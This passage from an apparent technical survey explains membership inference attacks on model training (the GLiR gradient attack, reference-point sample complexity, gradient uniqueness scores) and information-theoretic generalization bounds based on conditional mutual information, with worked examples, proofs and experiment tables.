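The first row also shows how slight the evidence is. The squared distance in $\Lambda$, multiplied by $b$, has an expected value of 423,150 if the target is absent and 421,850 if it is present, with a standard deviation of about 1300 in both cases. Including the target in the batch reduces the expected squared distance between the average gradient and the target's gradient by only 0.3%, but this is about one standard deviation.

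### The attack step by step

Leemann and colleagues turned the test into an attack, the Gradient Likelihood Ratio (GLiR) attack. For each update, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw reference points from the population and compute their gradients at the current parameters.
2. Estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from these gradients.
3. Compute the target's gradient $g$ and its atypicality $K$.
4. Compute the weighted squared distance between $m$ and $g$, scaled by roughly the batch size.
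5. Work out how likely a distance this short would be if the target were absent. This p-value comes from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared normal draws whose means are not zero.

The attacker adds up the logarithms of the p-values from all updates and flags the target if the sum falls below a threshold. For one update, this test is optimal if the Gaussian approximation holds and the estimates are accurate. For several updates, the optimal test by the Neyman–Pearson lemma uses the sum of the log-likelihood ratios, so the attack loses some power.

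Many other attacks need shadow models, sometimes hundreds, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how a test statistic behaves for members and non-members. GLiR needs none, because the distribution of its statistic is known from theory. It does require access to the gradient updates, so a participant in federated learning could use it but a customer who sees only predictions could not.

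### Experiments with one update and with five

When Leemann and colleagues simulated gradients with a known mean and covariance, the attack's error rates matched the theory. The match remained good when the gradients came from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, and when there were two parameters. It began to worsen only when batches were as small as five points.

They then attacked three real models. For CIFAR-10, they took a network pretrained to classify a similar set of photographs and trained only its last layer, which has 650 parameters, on 500 images. For Purchase, a set of shopping records, they trained 2580 parameters on 1970 records, again starting from a pretrained network. For Adult, which contains census data on income, they trained 1026 parameters from scratch on 790 records. They chose these sizes so that the predicted strength of the attack was the same for all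 three, $s\approx1.14$, or a true positive rate of 12% at 1% false positives. The attack was weaker than predicted when it used estimated means and covariances.

Using five updates improved the attack slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the other two datasets. If every update gave independent evidence, five updates would have raised the strength to $\sqrt5\times1.14\approx2.5$ and the true positive rate to nearly 60%.

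This is consistent with the Langevin case, where the error fell steadily because every update had fresh noise. In these experiments the batch was the entire training set, so the target had the same batch mates in all five updates. The model also changed so little between updates that each sample's gradient stayed almost the same, so the attacker in effect saw the same average five times.

In principle, a better attacker could extract more information from the five updates. The target's gradient changes little from one update to the next, but the gradients of its batch mates change equally little, so the ratio of these changes need not be small. To use the changes, the attacker would need to know how gradients vary jointly across all five updates, which for CIFAR-10 means a covariance matrix with 3250 rows instead of 650. GLiR treats the updates as independent and ignores this information.

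Leemann and colleagues also ran a likelihood-ratio attack that uses only the model's losses. After five updates, the loss-based attack did not work at all, while the gradient attack caught up to ten times as many training points at a false positive rate of 1%. The loss-based attack gradually began to work on models trained for longer.

### When the observer does not know the batches

With small random batches, the target is grouped with different samples each time, so the noise is largely new. But the observer usually doesn't know which batches contained the target, though Michel and colleagues mention that a subscription date or a round of federated learning can reveal when someone's data entered training.

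For one pass over shuffled data in $M$ batches, let $\lambda_t$ be the log-likelihood ratio the observer would compute if the target could only have been in batch $t$. If every batch is equally likely, the best test uses the average of the likelihood ratios:

$$\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{t=1}^{M}e^{\lambda_t}\right)$$

Adding up the $\lambda_t$ would be wrong here, because it would test whether the target was in every batch. Michel and colleagues study the averaged test and a simpler one that takes the largest $\lambda_t$ and makes no assumption about which batch is more likely to contain the target. In their simulations with Gaussian data, both tests lost power as the number of batches grew.

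The size of the loss depends on how strong the signal is. The table gives the true positive rate at 1% false positives for the test that uses the largest ratio, assuming the noise in different batches is independent.

| Batches to search | $s=1$ | $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (batch known) | 9% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 47% |
| 1000 | 1.1% | 11% |

A weak signal disappears among ten batches, while a strong one is still detectable among a thousand.

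Other developers draw a new random batch for every update. If the target is in the training data, it is in any given batch with probability $q=b/n$, so each update multiplies the likelihood ratio by $1-q+q\,e^{\lambda_t}$. An observer who knows the batches uses only the $qT$ updates that contain the target and reaches a strength of $s\sqrt{qT}$. An observer who doesn't know them has to use all $T$ updates, which adds noise but no signal, so for weak signals the strength is only $sq\sqrt T$.

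Substituting $s=\sqrt{D/b}$ gives a total strength of $\sqrt{ED/n}$, where $E=Tb/n$ is the number of passes through the data. For a fixed number of passes, the total strength doesn't depend on the batch size. Smaller batches make the target's contribution to an update easier to detect, but they also give the observer more updates to search, and for weak signals the two effects cancel.

When $s$ is not small, the target's batches begin to stand out and the observer does better than this. Leemann and colleagues adapt a formula from Dong and colleagues for long training runs with small batches:

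$$S=\sqrt2\,\frac{b\sqrt T}{n}\sqrt{e^{s^2}\Phi(1.5s)+3\Phi(-0.5s)-2}$$

In one of their settings, a model with 650 trainable parameters is trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 400 for ten passes, which makes 1200 updates. A single batch has $s=1.27$. An observer who knew the ten batches containing the target would reach a strength of 4.0 and identify about 96% of training points at a 1% false positive rate. By the formula, an observer who doesn't know them reaches 0.79 and identifies 6%. Both calculations assume independent updates, and the experiment with five updates suggests that this overstates what a practical attacker could achieve.

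### A privacy guarantee without added noise

Leemann and colleagues use these results to define a form of privacy. A training procedure is $\mu$-Gaussian membership inference private if, at every false positive rate, no attacker has a higher true positive rate than the best test for telling a draw from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ from a draw from $\mathcal N(\mu,1)$. (This $\mu$ is a strength like $s$, not the mean gradient.) Gaussian differential privacy sets the same limit, but for an attacker who may choose the target and all the other data. In Leemann and colleagues' definition, the target and the training data are random draws from the population.

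Differential privacy therefore implies the new guarantee, but the reverse is false. Ordinary training without noise isn't differentially private, but it can satisfy this weaker guarantee because its attacker doesn't know the other points.

Under this definition, the attacker can also choose how to divide false positives among the points. Suppose half of all points have $s=0.3$ and half have $s=3$. An attacker who allows 1% false positives on both halves catches 39% of training points. An attacker who allows 2% on the points with $s=3$ and none on the rest catches 41%, and the overall false positive rate is still 1%.

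In the formulas, capping gradients at length $C$ and adding noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to the batch average has the same effect as enlarging the batch from $b$ to $b+\tau^2b^2/C^2$. Whether training needs any noise depends on the privacy level $\mu$ the developer wants. Leemann and colleagues calculated that it needed none when $\mu$ was at least 0.86 on CIFAR-10, 1.43 on Adult and 1.84 on Purchase. The new guarantee required either no noise or the same amount as differential privacy. Models with the new guarantee were usually much more accurate than models with differential privacy at the same $\mu$.

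These calculations set $K$ equal to $D$, its average over the population, but a guarantee for everyone would need the maximum of $K$. People with unusual records have less protection than the stated $\mu$ suggests, and being identified may harm them most.

### How many reference points an attacker needs

The test assumes that the attacker knows $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. In practice, the attacker estimates them from reference points, and estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of computation. For a model with 650 parameters, $\Sigma$ has about 212,000 distinct entries, and for a small image classifier with 1.6 million parameters, it has more than a trillion. Michel and colleagues used 1000 reference points, and for larger networks they estimated the covariance of only the last layer.

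Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, asked how many reference points a successful attack needs. In their setting, an algorithm publishes the average of $n$ Gaussian data points in $D$ dimensions, plus noise whose standard deviation in every direction is $\rho$ times that of the data. An attacker with full knowledge of the population succeeds roughly when $D$ exceeds $n+n^2\rho^2$. This agrees with the formula for $s$, which the noise changes from $\sqrt{D/n}$ to $\sqrt{D/(n+n^2\rho^2)}$. The attack works well only when $s$ is at least about 1.

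An attacker who doesn't know the covariance also needs at least $n+n^2\rho^2$ reference points, up to a constant factor. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\rho=0.1$, that is about a million points, a hundred times the size of the training set. This holds for any $D$, even if the attacker only wants to catch 51% of training points at a 49% false positive rate. If the attacker knows the covariance but not the mean, about $1/\rho^2=100$ points are enough.

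Without added noise, $\rho=0$ and the requirement falls to about $n$, so ordinary training is easier to attack. The theorem also concerns attacks that must work for every covariance, so it doesn't show that any one algorithm is hard to attack with few reference points.

The result is a reason to doubt audits that find little leakage, because their tests may have been unable to benefit from more knowledge of the population. The usual attacks compute a statistic that doesn't depend on the population, such as the model's loss at the target, and use reference points only to set the threshold. About $n$ reference points are enough for that, and more don't help. GLiR builds the covariance into the statistic itself, so in principle it can keep improving with more reference points. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman conclude that existing audits may underestimate how much a model reveals.

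### Gradient uniqueness

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score that doesn't depend on any particular attack. For data point $j$ at one update, the gradient uniqueness is

$$\mathrm{GNQ}_j = g_j^\top\Big(\sum_{k\neq j} g_kg_k^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}g_j$$

where the sum runs over the other points in the data, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Apart from $\lambda$, and from the fact that it doesn't subtract the mean gradient, this is $K/b$ when the sum runs over one batch. It is therefore roughly the square of the strength $s$ of the GLiR test.

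Abdelghafar and colleagues use the score to bound how much information the finished model contains about whether point $j$ was in the training data. By the data processing inequality and the chain rule, this information is at most the sum of what each update reveals, and their bound on that sum rises with the point's total score over training.

The argument assumes that each possible data point enters the training set independently with probability at least one half, that batches are random, and that the entropy of a batch gradient is close to that of a Gaussian with the same covariance plus $\lambda I$. Ordinary training adds no noise, so the $\lambda I$ term is an artificial noise floor. When a model has more parameters than the batch has points, part of each gradient lies in directions that no other gradient in the batch shares, and only $\lambda$ keeps the score finite. The scores are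 therefore better for ranking points than for measuring information in bits. In one experiment, average scores for 20 news articles ranged from about 540 to 13,000, but a point's presence or absence is at most one bit of information.

Computing the score directly requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter. Abdelghafar and colleagues found an exact shortcut that instead uses a matrix $G$ of inner products between the gradients in a batch, which has one row per data point. If $h_j$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the score within the batch is $h_j/(1-h_j)$. Training already produces everything needed to compute $G$. For a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the calculation raised the time per update from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds. The drawback is that the shortcut has to use each batch in place of the whole population.

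To test the score, they trained GPT-2 further on 200 well-known facts and 200 invented falsehoods, such as a claim that spaghetti grows in underwater caves. The falsehoods tended to have higher scores. They then checked whether the model could complete each sentence exactly from its first 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). It completed all 20 of the sentences with the highest scores, compared with 5 and 9 in two random samples of 20. It completed 7 of the 20 sentences picked out by counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a sentence. Falsehoods were easier to extract in general, and all of the top 20 were falsehoods, so part of the score's success comes from separating falsehoods from facts.

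A high score doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. In an experiment with GPT-2 trained on news articles, the attack extracted 70% of the articles in the group with the highest scores and nearly 90% in the next group. A model can also reproduce a sentence that has a low score. For example, it can complete a famous fact that it learned from many other texts, so the completion is almost no evidence of whether that sentence was in the training data.

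## Why the generalization gap limits how well training points can hide

The tests described so far examine the updates in detail. A much cruder test needs only the model's loss at the point in question, and its advantage already equals the generalization gap. Yeom and colleagues proved this in a few lines. Take a loss between 0 and 1, and an attacker who flags a point as a training point with probability one minus the model's loss there. The true positive rate is then one minus the training loss, and the false positive rate is one minus the expected loss on fresh data, so

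$$\text{advantage} = (1-\text{training loss})-(1-\text{fresh loss}) = \text{gap}$$

where every quantity is an average over the draw of the training data and the randomness of training.

The classifier in the background section mislabels 3% of its training images and 11% of fresh ones. With the 0–1 loss, the attacker flags every image that the model labels correctly, so it flags 97% of training images and 89% of fresh ones. Its advantage is 0.08, the same as the gap. A single flag is very weak evidence that an image was in the training data, because if half of the images come from the training data, only 52% of the flagged ones do. On the CIFAR-10 network with a gap of 33 percentage points, the same attack has an advantage of 0.33.

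If the loss is at most some constant $B$, the attacker first divides it by $B$, and the advantage is the generalization gap divided by $B$. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so the argument applies to it only if it is capped.

The best test does at least as well as this crude one, so its advantage is at least as large as the gap. This holds for all three observers, since even the weakest can obtain the losses. So if a model has a large gap, its developer can't hide the training points from people who can look up its losses. By the same inequality, if even an observer who sees all the updates can't get an advantage above 0.05, the average gap is at most 0.05.

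Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can test whether a point was in the training set. With privacy level $\varepsilon$, swapping one training point changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, and Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker's advantage is then at most $e^\varepsilon-1$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the generalization gap is therefore at most 0.105. Above $\varepsilon=0.69$ the limit is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage.

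### The gap as a sum over candidate pairs

Using the inequality requires knowing how good the best test is, and nobody can compute that directly for most training procedures. Information is easier to handle because the chain rule lets us add it up over many updates. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) therefore bounds the gap by the information a model contains about the hidden bits.

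The analysis applies the candidate-pair game to all $n$ training points at once, with pairs $(A_i,B_i)$. Let $u_i=+1$ if $A_i$ goes into the training data and $u_i=-1$ if $B_i$ does. The $n$ unselected points exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them. All $2n$ points are independent draws from the same distribution, so the selected points form an ordinary random training set and the construction doesn't change the training.

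This information is the CMI of the finished model. Each point adds at most $\ln 2$ nats to it, so a procedure that publishes $k$ of its training points and nothing else has a CMI of $k\ln 2$. If we measured the information without conditioning on the pairs, publishing a single point with unlimited precision would count as infinite information, even though one point out of a thousand hardly affects generalization.

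The model never saw the leftover points, so its average loss on them is, in expectation, its loss on fresh data. The gap is therefore the average difference within pairs between the loss at the leftover point and the loss at the training point:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,\big(\ell(w,B_i)-\ell(w,A_i)\big)\right]$$

The sign $u_i$ makes sure that the training loss is always the one subtracted. For example, with four pairs and the 0–1 loss:

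| Pair | Loss at A | Loss at B | Training point | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | B | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | −1 |

The signed differences average 0.25. This equals the generalization gap, because the model is wrong on two of the four leftover points and one of the four training points.

If we replaced the real bits with new coin tosses, each difference would be as likely to count positively as negatively, and the average would be zero. A positive gap therefore requires the loss differences to depend on the real bits, which is possible only if the model contains information about them.

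### Proof for one pair

Fix one pair $A,B$ with hidden bit $u$, and let the other training points vary as usual. Let $d(w)=\ell(w,B)-\ell(w,A)$, which lies between −1 and 1, and let $I$ be the mutual information between $u$ and the finished model $w$. Then this pair's contribution to the gap, $\mathbb{E}[u\,d(w)]$, is at most $\sqrt{2I}$.

Let $P$ be the joint distribution of $u$ and $w$, and let $Q$ be the distribution after replacing $u$ with a new coin toss independent of the model. By the definition of mutual information, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=I$.

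The proof needs an inequality that holds for any function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

The derivation uses a third distribution $R$, which gives each outcome $x$ the probability $Q(x)\,e^{f(x)}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. The KL divergence of $P$ from $R$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)-\mathbb{E}_P[f]+\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Since this is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality.

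Now choose $f=\lambda\,u\,d(w)$ for some positive number $\lambda$. Under $Q$, the coin is fair whatever the model is, so for any given $w$ the expected value of $e^f$ is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{\lambda d}+e^{-\lambda d}\right)\le e^{\lambda^2d^2/2}\le e^{\lambda^2/2}$$

The first step follows from comparing the two power series term by term. The coefficient of $(\lambda d)^{2k}$ is $1/(2k)!$ on the left and $1/(2^k k!)$ on the right, which is never smaller. Putting this into the inequality gives $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[u\,d(w)]\le I+\lambda^2/2$, or

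$$\mathbb{E}[u\,d(w)]\le\frac{I}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2I}$, where each term equals $\sqrt{I/2}$ and the sum is $\sqrt{2I}$. Swapping A and B in the definition of $d$ gives the same bound for a negative contribution.

For all $n$ pairs together, take $f=\tfrac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i u_i d_i(w)$. Under $Q$ the $n$ coins are independent, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/2n}$, and the same steps lead to the bound of Steinke and Zakynthinou:

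$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}$$

The proof doesn't require $d$ to be a difference of losses, so we can replace $d$ with an attacker's guess, +1 for A and −1 for B. Then $\mathbb{E}[u\cdot\text{guess}]$ is the attacker's advantage. An attacker who guesses A with probability $(1+d)/2$ has an advantage equal to the pair's contribution to the gap. Averaged over pairs, the best attacker's advantage is therefore at least the gap and at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$.

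### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose a model reveals 0.02 nats per pair, or 1000 nats in total for 50,000 training points. The bound on the gap is then $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$. If the model reveals every bit, the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

A single hidden bit also has an exact limit. The largest possible advantage $\Delta$ with $I$ nats of information satisfies $\tfrac12[(1+\Delta)\ln(1+\Delta)+(1-\Delta)\ln(1-\Delta)]=I$.

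| Information per pair (nats) | Bound $\sqrt{2I}$ | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.69 (fully revealed) | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The simple square-root formula loses almost nothing when the amount of information is small, but it gives no guarantee once the information reaches 0.5 nats per pair, 72% of the maximum. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes CMI bounds as always non-vacuous, which is true of the square-root version only in the sense that it is always finite.

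An average gap near zero could also come from large positive gaps in some runs canceling large negative ones in others. Steinke and Zakynthinou limit how often this can happen by proving that the average squared gap is at most $(3\,\mathrm{CMI}+\ln3)/n$. At 0.02 nats per pair and a large $n$, the bound is about 0.06, so the gap can exceed 0.5 in at most 24% of runs.

### Recovering all the bits at once

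Haghifam and colleagues used Fano's inequality to show that a low CMI also limits anyone who tries to reconstruct the whole training set from the pairs. Before seeing the model, the observer's uncertainty about the bits is $n\ln2$, and afterwards it is $n\ln2-\mathrm{CMI}$ on average. Suppose the observer writes down all $n$ bits and makes at least one mistake with probability $e$. A helper could then remove the remaining uncertainty by revealing whether the answer is right, which takes at most $\ln2$ nats, and, if it is wrong, by supplying the right one, which takes at most $n\ln2$. So $n\ln2-\mathrm{CMI}\le\ln2+e\,n\ln2$, and

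$$e\ge1-\frac{\mathrm{CMI}+\ln2}{n\ln2}$$

With 1000 pairs and 0.02 nats per pair, the observer fails at least 97% of the time. The limit can't be much stricter, because a procedure that publishes its entire training set in 2.9% of runs, and nothing in the rest, also has a CMI of about 20 nats, and its observer succeeds in 2.9% of runs.

This protects individuals less than it seems to, since an observer who gets 999 of 1000 bits right still counts as having failed. The bound on the average advantage has a similar weakness. A procedure that always publishes one particular record out of 1000 has a CMI of 0.69 nats, so the average advantage is at most 0.037. However, the advantage against the person whose record is published is 1.

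### Bounding the gap point by point

The single-pair proof can be applied to every pair separately. If $I_i$ is the information about bit $i$ alone, given the pairs, then

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2I_i}$$

Haghifam and colleagues proved that the per-point bound is never worse than the CMI bound, partly because the hidden bits are independent, so the information about each bit adds up to at most the CMI. The sum can be much smaller. Suppose the training data are 100 coin tosses and the procedure publishes only whether the number of heads is even. Someone who knows all the pairs learns 0.69 nats about the bits jointly, but practically nothing about any one of them. The CMI bound on the gap is 0.12, while the per-point bound and the gap itself are practically zero.

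The other reason is that taking the square root before averaging gives a smaller result when the information is spread unevenly across the points. If a procedure reveals one of 100 points completely and nothing about the others, the CMI bound is again 0.12, but the per-point bound is $1.18/100$, or 0.012.

The observer also doesn't need to know the other pairs. Lu and colleagues list a version in which $I_i$ is the information for someone who knows only pair $i$, to whom the other training points act as noise. They compare the bounds on a learner that outputs the average of its coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and has the squared difference from a toss as its loss. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the values are:

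| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| CMI bound | 0.23 |
| Per-point bound, observer knows all pairs | 0.07 |
| Per-point bound, observer knows one pair | 0.05 |
| Best advantage, observer knows one pair | 0.04 |
| Gap | 0.005 |

The per-point bound is close to the best advantage, but the gap is eight times smaller than that advantage. Swapping a head for a tail changes the average by only 0.01 and the loss at either toss by about the same amount, but the bound must also cover losses that could change by as much as 1. With 10,000 tosses, the last bound would be 0.005 and the gap 0.00005. So this method can greatly overstate the gap even when its bound on the tests' advantage is close.

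### Seeing only the losses

The proof for one pair uses the model only through the loss difference $d(w)$, so it still works if $I$ is the information that $d(w)$ gives about the bit. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, arrange the possible observations in a chain in which the parameters determine the predictions on the two candidates, the predictions determine the two losses, and the losses determine their difference. By the data processing inequality, no step can add information about the bit, so each observation gives a bound at least as tight as the one before it. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (2022) uses the same argument to recover the parameter-based bounds from loss-based bounds.

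According to *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021), a deterministic training procedure often produces different parameters for every possible choice of the bits that select one training example from each pair. An observer who knows all the pairs could in principle retrain on each combination and see which one matches. The parameters then reveal every bit, and the generalization bound is 1.18 however well the model generalizes. Some accurate learners can't avoid revealing much of this information, as *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) recounts.

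When a model makes no errors on its training data, the information in the 0–1 loss difference determines the gap exactly. If the model mislabels one of the two candidates, that candidate must be the fresh one, and the observer learns the whole bit. If it labels both correctly, the observer learns nothing. The information per pair is thus the error rate on fresh data times $\ln2$. Wang and Mao proved this equality, and so

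$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n\ln2}\sum_{i=1}^n I(d_i;u_i)$$

Steinke and Zakynthinou had earlier shown that when the training loss is zero, the gap is at most $\mathrm{CMI}/(n\ln2)$, a bound that never exceeds 1. At 0.02 nats per pair, the bound is 0.03 instead of 0.2.

The equality also shows the minimum a model must reveal. The CIFAR-10 network from the background section classifies all its training images correctly but misclassifies 14.25% of fresh ones. Its loss differences therefore carry about 0.1 nats of information per pair, and its parameters carry at least as much. The same kind of network trained on random labels misclassifies 90% of fresh images. Its loss differences carry 0.62 nats per pair and identify the training image with certainty in 90% of pairs.

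A guarantee based only on losses covers just the loss function that the observer sees, while a limit on what the parameters reveal holds for every loss function with values between 0 and 1. Measuring the information in the losses also requires fresh points and many training runs, and the developer could use the fresh points to measure the gap directly.

### Limiting the information in advance

Bounds on the gap are most useful when we can derive them from the training procedure before training a model. Steinke and Zakynthinou collected several ways to do this. If the finished model depends on only $k$ of the training points, as when a few borderline examples determine the boundary between two classes, the CMI is at most $k\ln(2n)$. With $k=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, that is 122 nats, and the gap is at most 0.05. If a model can take only $2^m$ different values, its CMI is at most $m\ln2$. This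 bound is too large to be useful for a neural network with more parameters than training points.

Under differential privacy, the mutual information between the model and the training data is at most $\varepsilon^2n/2$, and the conditional mutual information (CMI) is never larger, so the generalization gap is at most $\varepsilon$. This improves on the bound of $e^\varepsilon-1$ from the attack of Yeom and colleagues, and it is useful up to $\varepsilon=1$, while the older bound is useful only up to 0.69.

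For Langevin training, the limit comes from adding up what the noisy updates reveal about each hidden bit.

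## A generalization bound that runs the test during training

Adding up the information in each noisy update separately counts some of it several times, because an observer who has nearly identified the training point learns little from further updates. The bound in Theorem 4.2 of Haghifam and colleagues accounts for this by letting the observer use evidence from earlier updates to predict the next one.

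### The cost of one prediction

As before, the observer knows everything except the hidden bit and the individual noise draws. Just before each update, the observer writes down a probability distribution for the new parameters. Someone who also knew the hidden bit could write down the correct distribution. The KL divergence of the correct distribution from the observer's measures how much worse the observer's prediction is at this update because they don't know the bit.

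Suppose the developer trained on A, and the observer currently gives A a probability of $\theta_t$. The correct distribution is a Gaussian, and the hidden point contributes $-\tfrac{\eta}{n}g_A$ to its centre. The observer uses a Gaussian with the same spread, but replaces $g_A$ with the weighted average $\theta_t g_A+(1-\theta_t)g_B$. The two centres then lie $\tfrac{\eta}{n}(1-\theta_t)\|\zeta_t\|$ apart, which is $(1-\theta_t)s_t$ standard deviations. For two Gaussians with equal spread, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. The cost of the update is therefore

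$$\tfrac12\,s_t^2\,e_t^2$$

where $e_t$ is the probability that the observer gives to the wrong candidate. In the worked example, where $s=0.1$, an undecided observer pays 0.00125 nats. An observer who already gives the right candidate 90% pays 0.00005 nats for the same update.

By the chain rule, the expected costs of all updates add up to the divergence for the whole trajectory, and the divergence for the finished model can't be larger. The step from this divergence to the gap resembles the proof for one pair. If the model really followed the observer's predictions, which don't depend on the coin, the loss difference between the fresh and the training candidate would average zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a quantity between −1 and 1 changes by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ when we replace one distribution with another. So the true average, which is the gap, satisfies

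$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[s_t^2e_t^2\big]}\;=\;\frac{1}{n\sqrt2}\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\beta_t\eta_t\|\zeta_t\|^2e_t^2\big]}$$

The inner expectation averages over the noise, with the data and the coin toss fixed, and the outer one averages over the data and the coin toss.

The theorem assumes only that the loss used for evaluation lies between 0 and 1. The developer can train on the logistic loss, with no limit on the step size or the length of the gradients. The bound also holds for any rule that turns past evidence into a belief. Bayes' rule gives the smallest expected squared error at every update because its guess is the conditional average, which minimizes that error.

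A large gradient difference increases the current update's contribution to the sum, but it also gives the observer strong evidence, which reduces the contribution of every later update.

### The bound in the worked example

An observer who ignores the evidence always has $e_t=\tfrac12$. Each update then adds 0.0025 under the square root, so the bound is $0.05\sqrt T$. It reaches 1, and so stops being useful, at $T=400$. With Bayes' rule the sum grows more slowly:

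| Updates | Bound without the test | Bound with the Bayesian test | Mean squared error of the belief | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 1600 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 3600 | 3.00 | 1.17 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

When the steps are small, the observer's total loss almost exactly equals the information that the trajectory contains about the hidden bit. This information is at most $\ln2$, so the bound levels off at or below $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$.

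The curve levels off because the observer has identified the training point, which doesn't mean that the model generalizes. The curve for a network that memorizes random labels would flatten in the same way, although that network's gap is 0.9. Flattening at a low value suggests a small gap, but the flattening itself is bad for privacy.

The last column of the table is also a limit on the gap, and it is always lower than the bound. A developer who simulates the test could estimate it directly by averaging $|2p-1|$ over many runs, where $p$ is the observer's final belief in A. The sum in Theorem 4.2 is still useful because it shows how much each part of training contributes.

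### Earlier bounds for Langevin training

Earlier bounds also add up a term for every update, but their prediction of each update uses only the current parameters. In the bound of Li, Luo and Qiao (2020), the term depends on the length of the gradients, and in the bound of Negrea and colleagues, it depends on the difference between a point's gradient and the average of the others. Neither term shrinks as the earlier updates reveal the training point, so both bounds can grow without limit.

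Haghifam and colleagues compared the formulas when no gradient is longer than some $L$. With $L=10$, which allows the gradient difference of 20 in the worked example, Li, Luo and Qiao's bound is $0.1\sqrt T$, that of Negrea and colleagues is $0.035\sqrt T$, and the new bound without the test is $0.05\sqrt T$. With the Bayesian test, the new bound drops below that of Negrea and colleagues only after about 800 updates, when both have reached 1 and are no longer useful.

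### Experiments on four networks

The gradient differences change during real training and are often far from the worst case, so Haghifam and colleagues simulated the bounds for four small networks. All four used full-batch Langevin training, with 100 runs each. They were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. One MNIST network had two fully connected hidden layers of 500 units, and the other three were convolutional. The CIFAR-10 network trained on 15,000 images and the others on 20,000. All errors and bounds in the table are percentages.

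| Network | Updates | Gap | New bound | New bound, tuned | Negrea and colleagues | Li, Luo and Qiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 700 | 0.55 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 21.0 | 245 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 900 | 0.88 | 44.7 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 600 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1300 | 3.71 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 82.9 | 599 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2300 | 32.9 | 71.8 | 63.0 | 4,113 | 20,754 |

The main version of the new bound used the erf function to turn evidence into a belief. For the tuned version, Haghifam and colleagues used half of the simulated runs to choose how quickly the belief responds to evidence, then computed the bound on the other half so that the tuning wouldn't make the result look better than it is.

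The new bound was the lowest in all four cases, but by very different margins. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the test was only slightly better than guessing, so the observer's predictions were hardly better than those of Negrea and colleagues. The two bounds were therefore close, and the gap between them widened as the test improved with further updates. On CIFAR-10, the new bound leveled off after about 600 updates, once the test's error was nearly zero, while the older bounds kept rising. The new bound leveled off similarly on Fashion-MNIST.

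The older bounds became so large on CIFAR-10 partly because of the noise schedule. The standard deviation of the noise fell by a factor of about 170, while the step size fell only from 0.15 to 0.06. By the end of training, a gradient difference of length 8 gave $s\approx1$ in a single update. The older bounds add a large term for each of these late updates, even though the observer has already identified the training sample.

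The CIFAR-10 value of 71.8% is hard to reconcile with a test that has almost no error. If the updates fully reveal the hidden bit, any method of predicting them has an average loss of at least $\ln 2$, and the formula then gives at least 1.18. A bound of 0.718 is possible only if the observer fully identifies the point in at most 61% of pairs. One possible explanation is that the simulation averaged in a different order from the theorem. The theorem averages the loss over the noise before taking the square root, and taking the root separately for each run gives a lower number. If the simulation did that, the correct CIFAR-10 value would be close to 1.18 or higher, which is too large to constrain the gap.

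### What four settings can show

The bound puts the four networks in the same order as the gap, but this is weak evidence that the bound captures what drives the gap. The bound of Negrea and colleagues gives the same order, and so does the number of updates. With only four settings, many quantities that grow during training would also give this order.

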